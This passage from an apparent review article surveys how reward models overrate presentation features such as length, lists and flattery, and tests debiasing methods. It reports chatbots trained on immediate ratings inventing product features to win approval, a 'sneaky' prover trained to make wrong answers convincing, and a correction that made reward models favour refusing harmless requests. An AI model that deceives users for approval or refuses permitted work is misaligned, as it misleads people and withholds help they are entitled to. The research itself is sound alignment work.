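miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model chooses the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from people's. A model can have the same skew as people and still often make different choices. For example, the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but on different pairs, so their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs.

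The four reward models disagreed with people on an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose answers with list structure about as often as people did and disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs, so this feature needed the least correction.

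Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons.

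This assumes that adding the feature never turns a worse answer into a better one. That is safe for vagueness, but if people rejected a set of instructions because it was hard to follow, formatting it as a list could make it the better answer. The feature also appears only in the losing answer of each new pair, so a reward model can fit these pairs by learning that lists are bad, when the aim was to teach it that lists don't matter. Adding lists to both answers in some pairs would make this less likely.

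| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 points | +3.8 points | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points | −5.4 to 14.9 |

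Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the whole improvement came from two features, vagueness and jargon. Across the other three, disagreement rose by an average of 1.7 points.

For list structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models' preference for structure had been about as strong as people's, and the training weakened it, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as overcorrection. With only 100 pairs, the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped. The largest gain, on vagueness, also needs some caution, because the researchers supplied the human judgements for that feature themselves, as the questions required expert knowledge of language technology.

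### Switching off formatting inside a reward model

All these methods treat the reward model as a black box that produces a score. Other methods change the model's internal activations as it processes an answer, which avoids retraining it.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and back again. Each number, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For example, one feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold type, whether they appear in a house advertisement or a company newsletter.

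To find the features that respond to formatting, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with formatting and then remove only the formatting. They scored each feature by taking the average difference in its activation between the formatted and plain versions and dividing it by a measure of how much that difference varied. This score favours features that respond strongly and consistently. They kept the ten features with the highest scores. Whenever the reward model processes a new answer, their method sets these ten to zero and converts the full list of feature values back into activations, which the reward model uses for the rest of its computation.

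They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which asks a reward model to choose between right and wrong answers in different styles. The correction raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%, when the wrong answer had the better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 1.0 point when the formatting was the same, and by 5.1 points when the right answer had the better formatting. Even after the correction, the reward models did little better than chance when the wrong answer had the better formatting, so formatting can't be their only problem.

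Because the paired answers have the same words, comparing them isolates the effect of formatting better than comparing long answers with short ones. The method still assumes that formatting has no value of its own. It can measure how much a list adds to a score, but not whether the list would help someone find the daily limit on a medicine.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between the activations of formatted and plain answers from every answer's activations. This reduced the reward models' overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to chance. They conclude that the sparse autoencoder is necessary, because the raw activations mix formatting with substance.

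Fein and colleagues had more success with a simple method, though on different features. They calculated the average difference between the activations for wordy and concise answers in the final layer and scaled it to a direction p of length 1. They then removed only the part of each answer's activations h that lies along that direction:

new h = h − (p · h) p

Removing the direction for length reduced both the older reward model's preference for wordy answers and the newer ones' preference for short ones, without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which would teach a chatbot to sound certain when it is wrong. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this preference. The method worked less well on flattery, probably because no single direction captures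 it.

### Holding neurons at their usual level

Shinoda and colleagues also used the idea of a controlled direct effect, but treated neurons, the individual units of the reward model's network, as the mediators. Using 500 examples, they looked for the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, and the share of words that an answer repeats from the question.

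When the reward model scores a new answer, their method replaces the activity of those neurons with its median over the 500 examples. If m* stands for these fixed values, the comparison between two answers becomes

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The selected neurons now have the same activity for both answers, so a difference in length can't affect the scores through them. The method changes 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's.

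In the experiment with Llama and GRM, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, whereas the length penalty had raised one and lowered the other. Both win rates rose in three of the four combinations of trained model and reward model. In the fourth, Gemma with GRM, the ordinary win rate fell slightly. The trained models scored close to models trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, about ten times the size of FsfairX.

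It is less clear that the gains came from removing bias. After the correction, the FsfairX reward model preferred the longer answer in 63.4% of pairs, up from 63.2%, and its preference for bold type also rose slightly. Yet win rates improved, and the trained models' answers stayed about as long as without the correction. Either the correction improved the reward model's choices in some way that these counts don't measure, or the gains of one to two points come partly from chance differences between training runs.

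The method assumes that neurons whose activity correlates with answer length carry little else of value. But a neuron that becomes more active as answers get longer might respond to the number of words, or to how fully an answer covers the question. The correlation doesn't show which, and holding the neuron constant removes both kinds of information.

### Learning which factors to ignore

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the wanted and unwanted parts of a text before training a reward model. The method needs a marker for the unwanted part, such as whether an answer contains a certain phrase. A network compresses each text into two sets of numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from them. The first set may vary with the marker, while a penalty pushes the second to be statistically independent of it.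 The reward model then takes only the second set as input.

Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under certain conditions, this recovers all the factors independent of the marker and nothing else. The main condition is that changing the marker noticeably changes the distribution of the unwanted factors.

In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to training answers so that it usually appeared in the preferred one, then weakened or reversed that link in the test. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47%, while theirs stayed at 63% or above. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The ordinary model's worst-case accuracy was 31%, and theirs was 60%. These are large improvements, but the researchers had planted the biases themselves and used small, old language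 models, and their worst-case accuracy was only 10 to 13 points above guessing.

The proof guarantees that the method removes everything associated with the marker, which is desirable only if all of it is unwanted. In the shoe reviews, that was true by design, since mentioning colour doesn't make a review positive. If the marker were length, the method would treat thoroughness as part of the bias, because thorough answers tend to be long.

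Ng and colleagues also show that, in theory, comparing several raters can remove the need for a marker. If each rater cares about the real merits of an answer and some irrelevant features of their own, the factors they all share must be the real merits. This requires that no irrelevant feature appeals to everyone. If all the raters like tidy lists merely for their looks, the method will treat tidy lists as a merit. It will also discard any real merit that even one rater ignores.

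## What do users lose when presentation is discounted?

An answer helps people only if it is right and they understand it, so a developer who scores answers on only one of these can end up with a less useful chatbot. Suppose a developer has to choose between three versions of a chatbot. Version A writes densely, B writes clearly, and C simplifies so much that it is often wrong.

| Version | Answers that are right | Readers who understand the answer | Readers who understand a right answer | Readers who understand a wrong answer |
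|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

B leaves the most readers with a right answer they understand, but a developer who scores only content picks A, and one who rewards only ease of reading picks C.

The last two columns assume that people understand right and wrong answers equally often, but B helps the most readers even without that assumption. At most 50% of readers can benefit from either A or C, because only half of readers understand A and only half of C's answers are right. With B, 20% of readers get a wrong answer and 20% don't understand the answer they get, so at least 60% benefit, however much those two groups overlap.

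B can still be the worse choice if mistakes are costly, because more of its readers understand a wrong answer and may act on it. Let G be the benefit of understanding a right answer and L the harm of understanding a wrong one. B is better than A if

0.64G − 0.16L > 0.45G − 0.05L

which means that L must be less than about 1.7 times G. That is likely for a question about grammar, but not for one about drug doses.

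A developer who discounts presentation usually starts with a reward model that leans towards C. A mild correction may lead to B, while a heavy one can go past B to A.

### Easy and hard comparisons

RM-Bench, the test of reward models described earlier, shows how far a correction has gone. Each of its 1,327 prompts has right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine combinations. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy combinations, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

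Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a judgement of substance and a bonus for style. Let q be the right answer's lead in substance and s the bonus for the more elaborate style. The right answer's total lead is then

Easy: q + s

Normal: q

Hard: q − s

Removing the bonus should lower accuracy on the easy split and raise it on the hard split until both are close to accuracy on the normal split. So a fall on the easy split doesn't prove that the reward model has become worse at judging substance, because it may have lost only the right answers it had picked for their style.

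Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, made this trade deliberately. They trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers and estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's errors on each split. They then set a target of more errors on the easy split and fewer on the hard one, and calculated a new weight for every pair:

weight of pair j = 1 + α × sⱼ

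Here sⱼ is positive if the pair pushes the model towards the target and negative if it pushes the model away, and α is the strength of the correction. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

They also tried a finer version, with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. For comparison, they made a correction that set the weights using only the difference in length.

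| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Patterning, same target for all questions | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Patterning, separate targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Length-only correction | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

The length-only correction went much too far, turning a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. The reward model then did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the right one was. The correction also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 9.4 points, while patterning with a single target lowered it by 1.4. But Wang and colleagues ran the correction only once and matched its strength to patterning's instead of tuning it, so a milder length correction might do much better.

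Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the more elaborate answer is right. Let e be the share of comparisons in which it is, among those where the styles differ. Patterning with a single target then changes accuracy by

14.2 × (1 − e) − 14.0 × e

percentage points. This is positive only if e is below about 50%. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 65% for patterning with separate targets and 42% for the length-only correction.

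RM-Bench fixes e at 50%, but it may differ for real answers. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. If people always chose the better answer, the single-target correction would lower accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, and the correction with separate targets would raise it slightly. But people may have chosen some answers because they were long, so these figures don't show how often the longer answer was better.

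### Harmless questions

Users would probably notice one loss that the averages don't show. RM-Bench includes 157 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to answer rather than refuse. On the easy split, the ordinary reward model preferred the answer 96.3% of the time, but only 52.2% of the time after patterning with a single target. Even when the styles matched, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. A chatbot trained on the scores after patterning would probably refuse more harmless requests.

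Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall on the easy split to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning reversed the preference in more than a quarter of these pairs and reduced their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers set their weights back to 1, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the hard split remained.

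Answering a question nearly always takes more words than refusing to, so a correction that treats those words as mere style also penalises the help they contain. Wang and colleagues compared refusals with other short answers and estimated that length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight. The correction was therefore also affecting something specific to refusals.

Setting separate targets avoided most of this damage, and accuracy on the easy split for harmless questions fell by only 1.7 points. But separate targets lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, about three times as much as the single target did.

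A reward model that judges substance well may not require this trade-off. One model trained on 40 million pairs scored 97.6% on the easy split, 96.9% on the normal one and 93.5% on the hard one, so it nearly always ranked the right answer higher, whatever the style.

### Filters and length penalties

Removing biased examples from the training data can also go wrong, though it seems safer than reweighting the data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 pairs of answers and added artificial pairs, which made up only about 2% of the data. The answers in each artificial pair differed only in formatting, and the label always favoured the one with bold type or a list. The reward model still came to prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

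Training without the artificial pairs brought these figures down to 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. But accuracy also fell in all four categories of RewardBench, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that simple filtering weakens what the reward model learns about quality.

It is hard to see why accuracy on RewardBench would fall, because the artificial pairs contained no information about quality. Two other methods removed the preference for formatting almost as completely and had higher average accuracy on RewardBench than ordinary training. This counts against the explanation that the better answers in RewardBench tend to have more formatting, so that a preference for it raises the score. The loss may therefore come from chance differences between training runs, and it isn't good evidence that removing a formatting bias lowers accuracy.

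Li and colleagues developed one of those two methods. It trains a small network to predict which answer in a pair has the unwanted feature, using the reward model's internal activations, and changes the reward model to make that prediction harder.

The same researchers tested a plain length penalty by training Llama 3.1 8B with it and comparing the result with the same model trained with an ordinary reward model. With the penalty, accuracy was lower on eight of nine tests, and the average fell from 63.3% to 61.4%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.6% to 76.0%. Accuracy rose only on a reading test, by 25 points, so the average understates how widespread the losses were. With a second model, the average fell by only 0.4 points, and four of the nine scores rose.

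The loss in mathematics likely occurs because a language model uses its written steps to work out the answer. A person can solve a problem on paper and then write a short explanation, but a model penalized for length may leave out steps it needs to solve the problem. The penalty would then change the answer's content as well as its presentation.

Choosing between finished solutions avoids this risk, because the choice can't affect how a model works. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The reward models gave steps higher scores after a language model had made them wordier without changing their meaning. In the main experiment, Llama 3 70B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one whose weakest step had the highest score.

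Zheng and colleagues warn that a length penalty alone can lower accuracy by removing useful steps along with redundant ones, but their evidence is thin. One results table shows accuracy on a set of 500 problems falling from 44.8% to 43.2% with the penalty. The 43.2% is probably a misprint, because another table gives 44.8% for the same setup, and the average printed beside the 43.2% is correct only if the true value is 44.8%. If it is a misprint, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction across three models and two sets of problems. The chosen solutions were 6% to 14% shorter on average with the penalty.

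Some of the more elaborate corrections did worse. Locally weighted regression, the more flexible method described earlier, lowered accuracy on the 500 problems by 5.8 to 7.4 points. With Llama 3, it led the reward model to pick longer solutions than it did without the correction. The method was designed for whole answers rather than single steps, which may be why it failed.

Zheng and colleagues' full method, which combines a penalty with a learned estimate of the length bias, raised Llama 3's accuracy on these problems from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut the average length from 556 tokens to 313. Discounting length helped users in this case, apparently because the bias had favored wordier solutions over better ones.

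### When only correctness counts

A developer who rewards only correct answers gives presentation no weight. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of training on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and found that it can make solutions less legible (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). According to The Decoder, people made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking more legible ones.

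Kirchner and colleagues trained models against each other in a game to make solutions easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

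The sneaky prover matters because a verifier can be biased. If the verifier scored solutions higher for having numbered steps, for example, the helpful prover could learn to number its steps without making them any easier to check. The sneaky prover would learn to do the same, so the verifier would have to stop relying on numbering. That should leave features that wrong solutions can't easily copy, such as steps that follow from one another.

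OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the verifier became harder to fool during training, and that people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. It presents this as evidence that text weak models can verify is also easier for people to evaluate. But people became less accurate at checking solutions from the sneaky prover, which was trained to make wrong answers convincing. The same training produced both provers, so the benefit to users depends on the developer releasing the helpful one.

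The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. In the invented example, moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 10 points, but B is still the better choice if more than about 56% of readers understand it, because 0.80 × 0.56 is about 0.45, which matches A. But someone who only wants the final number in a calculation gains nothing from a more legible solution and still gets less accurate answers.

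*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training two models. A solver first learns to be as accurate as possible. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's finished solutions so they are easier to check, without changing the answer. If this worked perfectly, it could combine A's accuracy with B's clarity, and 72% of readers would understand a right answer. But a translator can also make mistakes, as Google's model did when it simplified the passage about lung disease.

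The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar problem in 2025. It had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model became good at reasoning, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The company first trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable worked examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people found the result easier to read.

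### Asking for shorter answers

Developers can also shorten answers by telling a chatbot to be concise, but the instruction may change more than length. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, gave three language models the opening messages of 200 conversations. They asked for a reply in one of 12 styles, such as concise, friendly or detailed, or gave no style instruction. Another language model then compared each styled reply with a neutral one on all 12 qualities.

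The judge rated the concise reply as more expert than the neutral one only 25.6% of the time, and as more helpful 23.2% of the time. Asking for efficiency also shortened replies but lowered their ratings less. The judge rated those replies as more expert than the neutral ones 37.8% of the time, and as more helpful 33.8% of the time.

An LLM rated the replies, not people, and LLM judges often favour longer text, so the result may partly reflect the judge's bias. Cho and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem also suggests this, because the replies seemed expert again only once they were no longer concise. When Llama 3 was asked to be both concise and expert, the judge rated its replies as more expert than neutral ones 70.9% of the time, up from 28.1%, but as more concise only 48.2% of the time, down from 81.2%.

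In a later version of the experiment, the researchers set the same target length for styled and neutral replies and still found side effects. For example, when they asked one of Google's Gemma models to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judge rated its replies as more professional than the neutral ones only 16% of the time. So length can't explain every side effect, though this doesn't show whether concise answers are less expert or only seem so to the judge.

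### From reward models to readers

None of these experiments compared people who used a chatbot trained with a corrected reward model with people who used an ordinary one. That users lose something is therefore an inference, which combines two kinds of evidence:

change in outcome = change in how often a feature appears × effect of the feature on the outcome

Tests of models can estimate the first factor, and randomised experiments on readers can estimate the second. The chatbot described earlier gave structured answers 50% of the time before training and 96% of the time after strong training with a bonus for structure. Removing the bonus would bring it back to 50%. On the painkiller label, separate lines reduced the share of people who went over the daily limit by 17.8 percentage points. If every question were like that label, removing the bonus would raise the share over the limit by 0.46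 × 17.8, or about 8 percentage points.

Few questions are like that one, and the experiment on the label was small. For many other questions, a list doesn't change what readers do. A correction can also help readers. In the experiments on expressed confidence, long explanations made people surer of the model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so cutting those explanations would save time and reduce misplaced trust. Users could lose or gain overall, depending on what they ask and which features the correction removes.

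A direct trial would randomly assign people to the two chatbots and test what they understood or did. If the effect were as small as the 4-point gain from plainer wording in the Google experiment, the trial would need about 2,400 people in each group, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

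## How can training keep the presentation that helps?

Developers can keep helpful presentation by rewarding what readers understand and do after reading an answer. Ratings collected straight after a conversation are a poor substitute, because people can't mark an answer down for a mistake they haven't noticed. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chatbot's help, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The chatbot asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of every three answers broke a requirement in the participant's instructions. People who had answered the questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

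### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing raters the consequences of an answer before asking for their feedback. Real consequences can take months to appear and can hurt people, so a language model simulates them.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely claims that one of them has 8K, which leaves the shopper 90% sure of it. The purchase then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the shopper rates the chatbot highly. An honest answer would lead to no purchase, worth 0. Once the shopper has bought the television and seen that it lacks 8K, the purchase turns out to be worth −1, so the honest answer was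 better.

The two kinds of feedback estimate different things:

foresight value = E[utility, given what the user believes after the answer]

hindsight value = E[utility, given what the simulator knows without seeing the answer]

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision, because its answer doesn't change the simulator's facts. A simulator with wrong facts will reward some bad advice, but it won't reward the chatbot for making a product sound better than it is.

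Liang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B play both the shopper and the simulator. They scored a purchase's utility as −1 if it missed the requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for utility. After training on hindsight feedback, it averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for utility. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, utility was still 0.12.

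They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who each made one purchase with help from one version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed, although one chatbot had left people much worse off. This is mostly evidence about content, because the model trained on immediate feedback had learned to invent product features. Ratings made in hindsight should also favour a better layout, because a rater who learns that a patient took twelve tablets will prefer the label that prevents this mistake. But such ratings will help only if simulated patients misread labels the way real patients do.

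Hindsight ratings also can't penalise an omission that the user never discovers. In one example, a shopper needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the more expensive one. The shopper buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and sees no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the rater sees the facts about every option. That rater would catch the omission, but outside a simulation usually nobody has all those facts.

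### Questions before and after reading

For an explanation, the natural outcome to reward is what the reader learns. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, have readers answer the same questions before and after reading a text, without looking back at it:

gain = share correct after − share correct before

They also use a normalised version, which divides the gain by the share of questions the reader got wrong at first.

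In a test of the measure with 30 undergraduates and 30 research topics, students answered 80% of questions correctly after reading a news article, 75% after the original abstract and 49% after a social media post. The gains from articles and abstracts did not clearly differ, but the articles took 168 seconds to read and the abstracts 92. A reward based only on gain would ignore that difference in reading time. A developer could subtract a small amount for each second of reading, which would penalise padding but not length that teaches something.

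Testing every draft on people is too expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader. A language model that simply answered as a student was far too accurate and never answered "I do not know". They therefore gave it personas based on the real students, had it answer from a short note of what it would remember, and let it choose "I do not know". They also had it give a probability for each option and drew its answer from those probabilities. The simulated readers' overall shares of right, wrong and "don't know" answers then came close to the students'. But the correlation between simulated and human gains was only 0.26, so the simulator only weakly predicted which texts taught people most.

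They then trained a small model to write science news, using only example articles with a positive simulated gain, and compared it with a more elaborate writing system built on the same model. People answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading the trained model's articles and 85.5% after reading the other system's. The trained model's normalised gain was also higher (0.78 against 0.72, p = 0.048), but the plain gain was nearly the same (45.7 and 44.6 points). In a separate test, people preferred the trained model's articles 87% of the time, a much larger difference than the one in learning. The comparison doesn't show how much the simulated reader contributed, since training on unfiltered articles might have helped as well.

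Soós and colleagues warn that a writer could raise its score by making the answers easy to find while dropping nuance and scientific caution. One defence is to have someone who has read only the source write the questions, include some about the limits of the finding, and never show them to the writer.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's explanations of its own behaviour. It scores an explanation by how well an outside reader or program can use it to predict what the model will do, so an explanation that merely sounds reasonable would score nothing.

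### Do simulated readers fail where people do?

A simulated reader can improve presentation only if it has trouble with the same answers as people do, and the evidence from medicine is discouraging so far. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Chatbots that received the full description named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, even though the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more. Much of the drop therefore happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, and better presentation might reduce it.

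When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did in a scenario had no relationship to how well people did. A developer who rewrote the chatbot's answers until simulated patients succeeded might therefore fix none of the things that confused real patients.

Simulated readers also respond differently from people to confident wording. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared several models with people in an earlier experiment, who saw the start of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often the models and the people relied on answers about law.

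| Reader | Strong confidence | Moderate confidence | Weak confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi 3.5 | 85.8% | 87.8% | 69.3% |

A developer who tested hedges on Qwen would conclude that hardly anyone trusts a chatbot, while one who used Phi would conclude that hedges make little difference. A larger model, Mistral Small, did better in a second version of the test, but its rates still differed from people's by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with an average error of 4.6 points from assuming no difference.

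These are small or old models, but newer ones may not solve the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used a customer service chatbot. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave higher ratings than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Tuning presentation on simulated users could therefore suit some readers at the expense of others.

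Liang and colleagues' simulated shopper matched people much more closely. In ten scenarios, it always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and it made the same purchases 95% of the time. But a shopper only has to notice whether the chatbot claimed a product had a certain feature. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, then choose from about two suggested conditions, which were mostly wrong. Simulated readers may be most reliable on tasks that leave little room for misunderstanding, where presentation matters least.

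Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train simulators until a judge has trouble telling their replies from a real user's. That could make simulated users sound more human without giving them a real reader's misconceptions. Another approach is to build readers' limits into the simulator. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) uses learners whose answers are chosen from a simulated memory that includes misconceptions, and *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) tests a model of reading against people's comprehension under time pressure. A developer should first check that the version of an answer that works better for the simulator also works better for real readers.

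### Correcting a feature toward its effect

Most of the debiasing methods described earlier try to remove a reward model's bonus for a feature such as lists. If lists help readers, the right bonus isn't zero. Let s be the bonus that the reward model gives to lists and e their measured effect on readers, in percentage points of correct decisions. The developer should then subtract

correction = s − k × e

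where k converts percentage points into the reward model's units. To find k, the developer can compare answers that have the same presentation but different content. If a content improvement that raises correct decisions by 40 points also raises the score by 2, k is 0.05.

In the earlier example, the bonus for structure was 0.64. If lists raise correct decisions by 5 points, the bonus should be 0.25, so the developer should subtract 0.39. If lists have no effect, the developer should remove the whole bonus. If they help as much as separate lines did on the painkiller label, about 18 points, the developer should raise the bonus to 0.9. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with people's choices. This method would use what happened to readers in place of people's choices.

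To measure e, researchers could write each answer with and without a list and have independent checkers confirm that both versions make the same claims. They would plant an error in some of the answers. They would then randomly assign the versions to readers, some of whom know the subject, and give them different tasks, such as finding one fact, comparing options or following an argument. Each reader would report the key facts, make a decision, and answer again a week later without the text. The researchers would also record reading time and ratings, so they could see where ratings mislead.

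The planted errors have to be ones that readers can find, because if nobody can spot an error, no presentation will seem to help. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, only 6 of 21 people noticed that an answer broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed that an answer contradicted its source.

Estimates for narrow groups will be noisy, and a developer shouldn't take them at face value. The 18-point effect on the painkiller label has a standard error of about 9 points. Suppose that the effects of lists on different tasks average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The best estimate for the label is then

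4 + 25 / (25 + 81) × (18 − 4) ≈ 7 points

The cost of testing depends mostly on how finely the developer divides readers and tasks. Detecting a 4-point effect takes about 4,800 people if each answers one question. Liang and colleagues paid participants $1.10 for about five minutes, and at that rate the test would cost about $5,300. Detecting a 4-point difference between the effects on two kinds of reader takes about four times as many people and would cost about $21,000. Doing this for five features and four kinds of task would cost about $420,000, before platform fees, follow-ups and the work of writing the answers. Testing wrong answers as thoroughly as right ones would double the total, though asking each person several questions would reduce it. Large developers can afford this, but a university group probably can't.

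The results could still mislead. Once training changes how often a chatbot uses lists, the chatbot will use them in answers unlike those in the experiment, so the developer needs to measure the effect again on the new model. A developer could also choose tasks on which its preferred style does well, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the tasks in advance. If confused readers skip the follow-up, a bad presentation will look better than it is.

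### Fitting the answer to the reader

If effects differ between readers, one style for everyone wastes some of the benefit. Suppose that a list raises correct decisions by 10 points for 60% of readers and lowers them by 5 points for the rest. Giving everyone the list produces an average gain of 4 points. Giving it only to those it helps produces 6. But a chatbot has to guess who they are, and if it guesses correctly 75% of the time for both groups, the gain is

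0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 5 = 4 points

which is no better than the list for everyone. When the chatbot can't guess that well, it could ask the reader or put a short answer first and the detail below.

Asking people which style they like is easier, but it doesn't show which style helps them. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 148 students about advice on personal problems. Many preferred a chatbot that acted like a friend to one that acted like a coach, and their preferences varied with their wellbeing and their trust in AI. In another part of the research, people with experience of giving advice ranked replies to requests for help with self-discipline. Human replies that a language model had edited ranked first for overall effectiveness, but edited GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The wording of the rating question can therefore change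 which style a developer trains. Even the ranking for long-term benefit was a prediction, because nobody tried the advice to see whether it worked.

### What developers ask of their models

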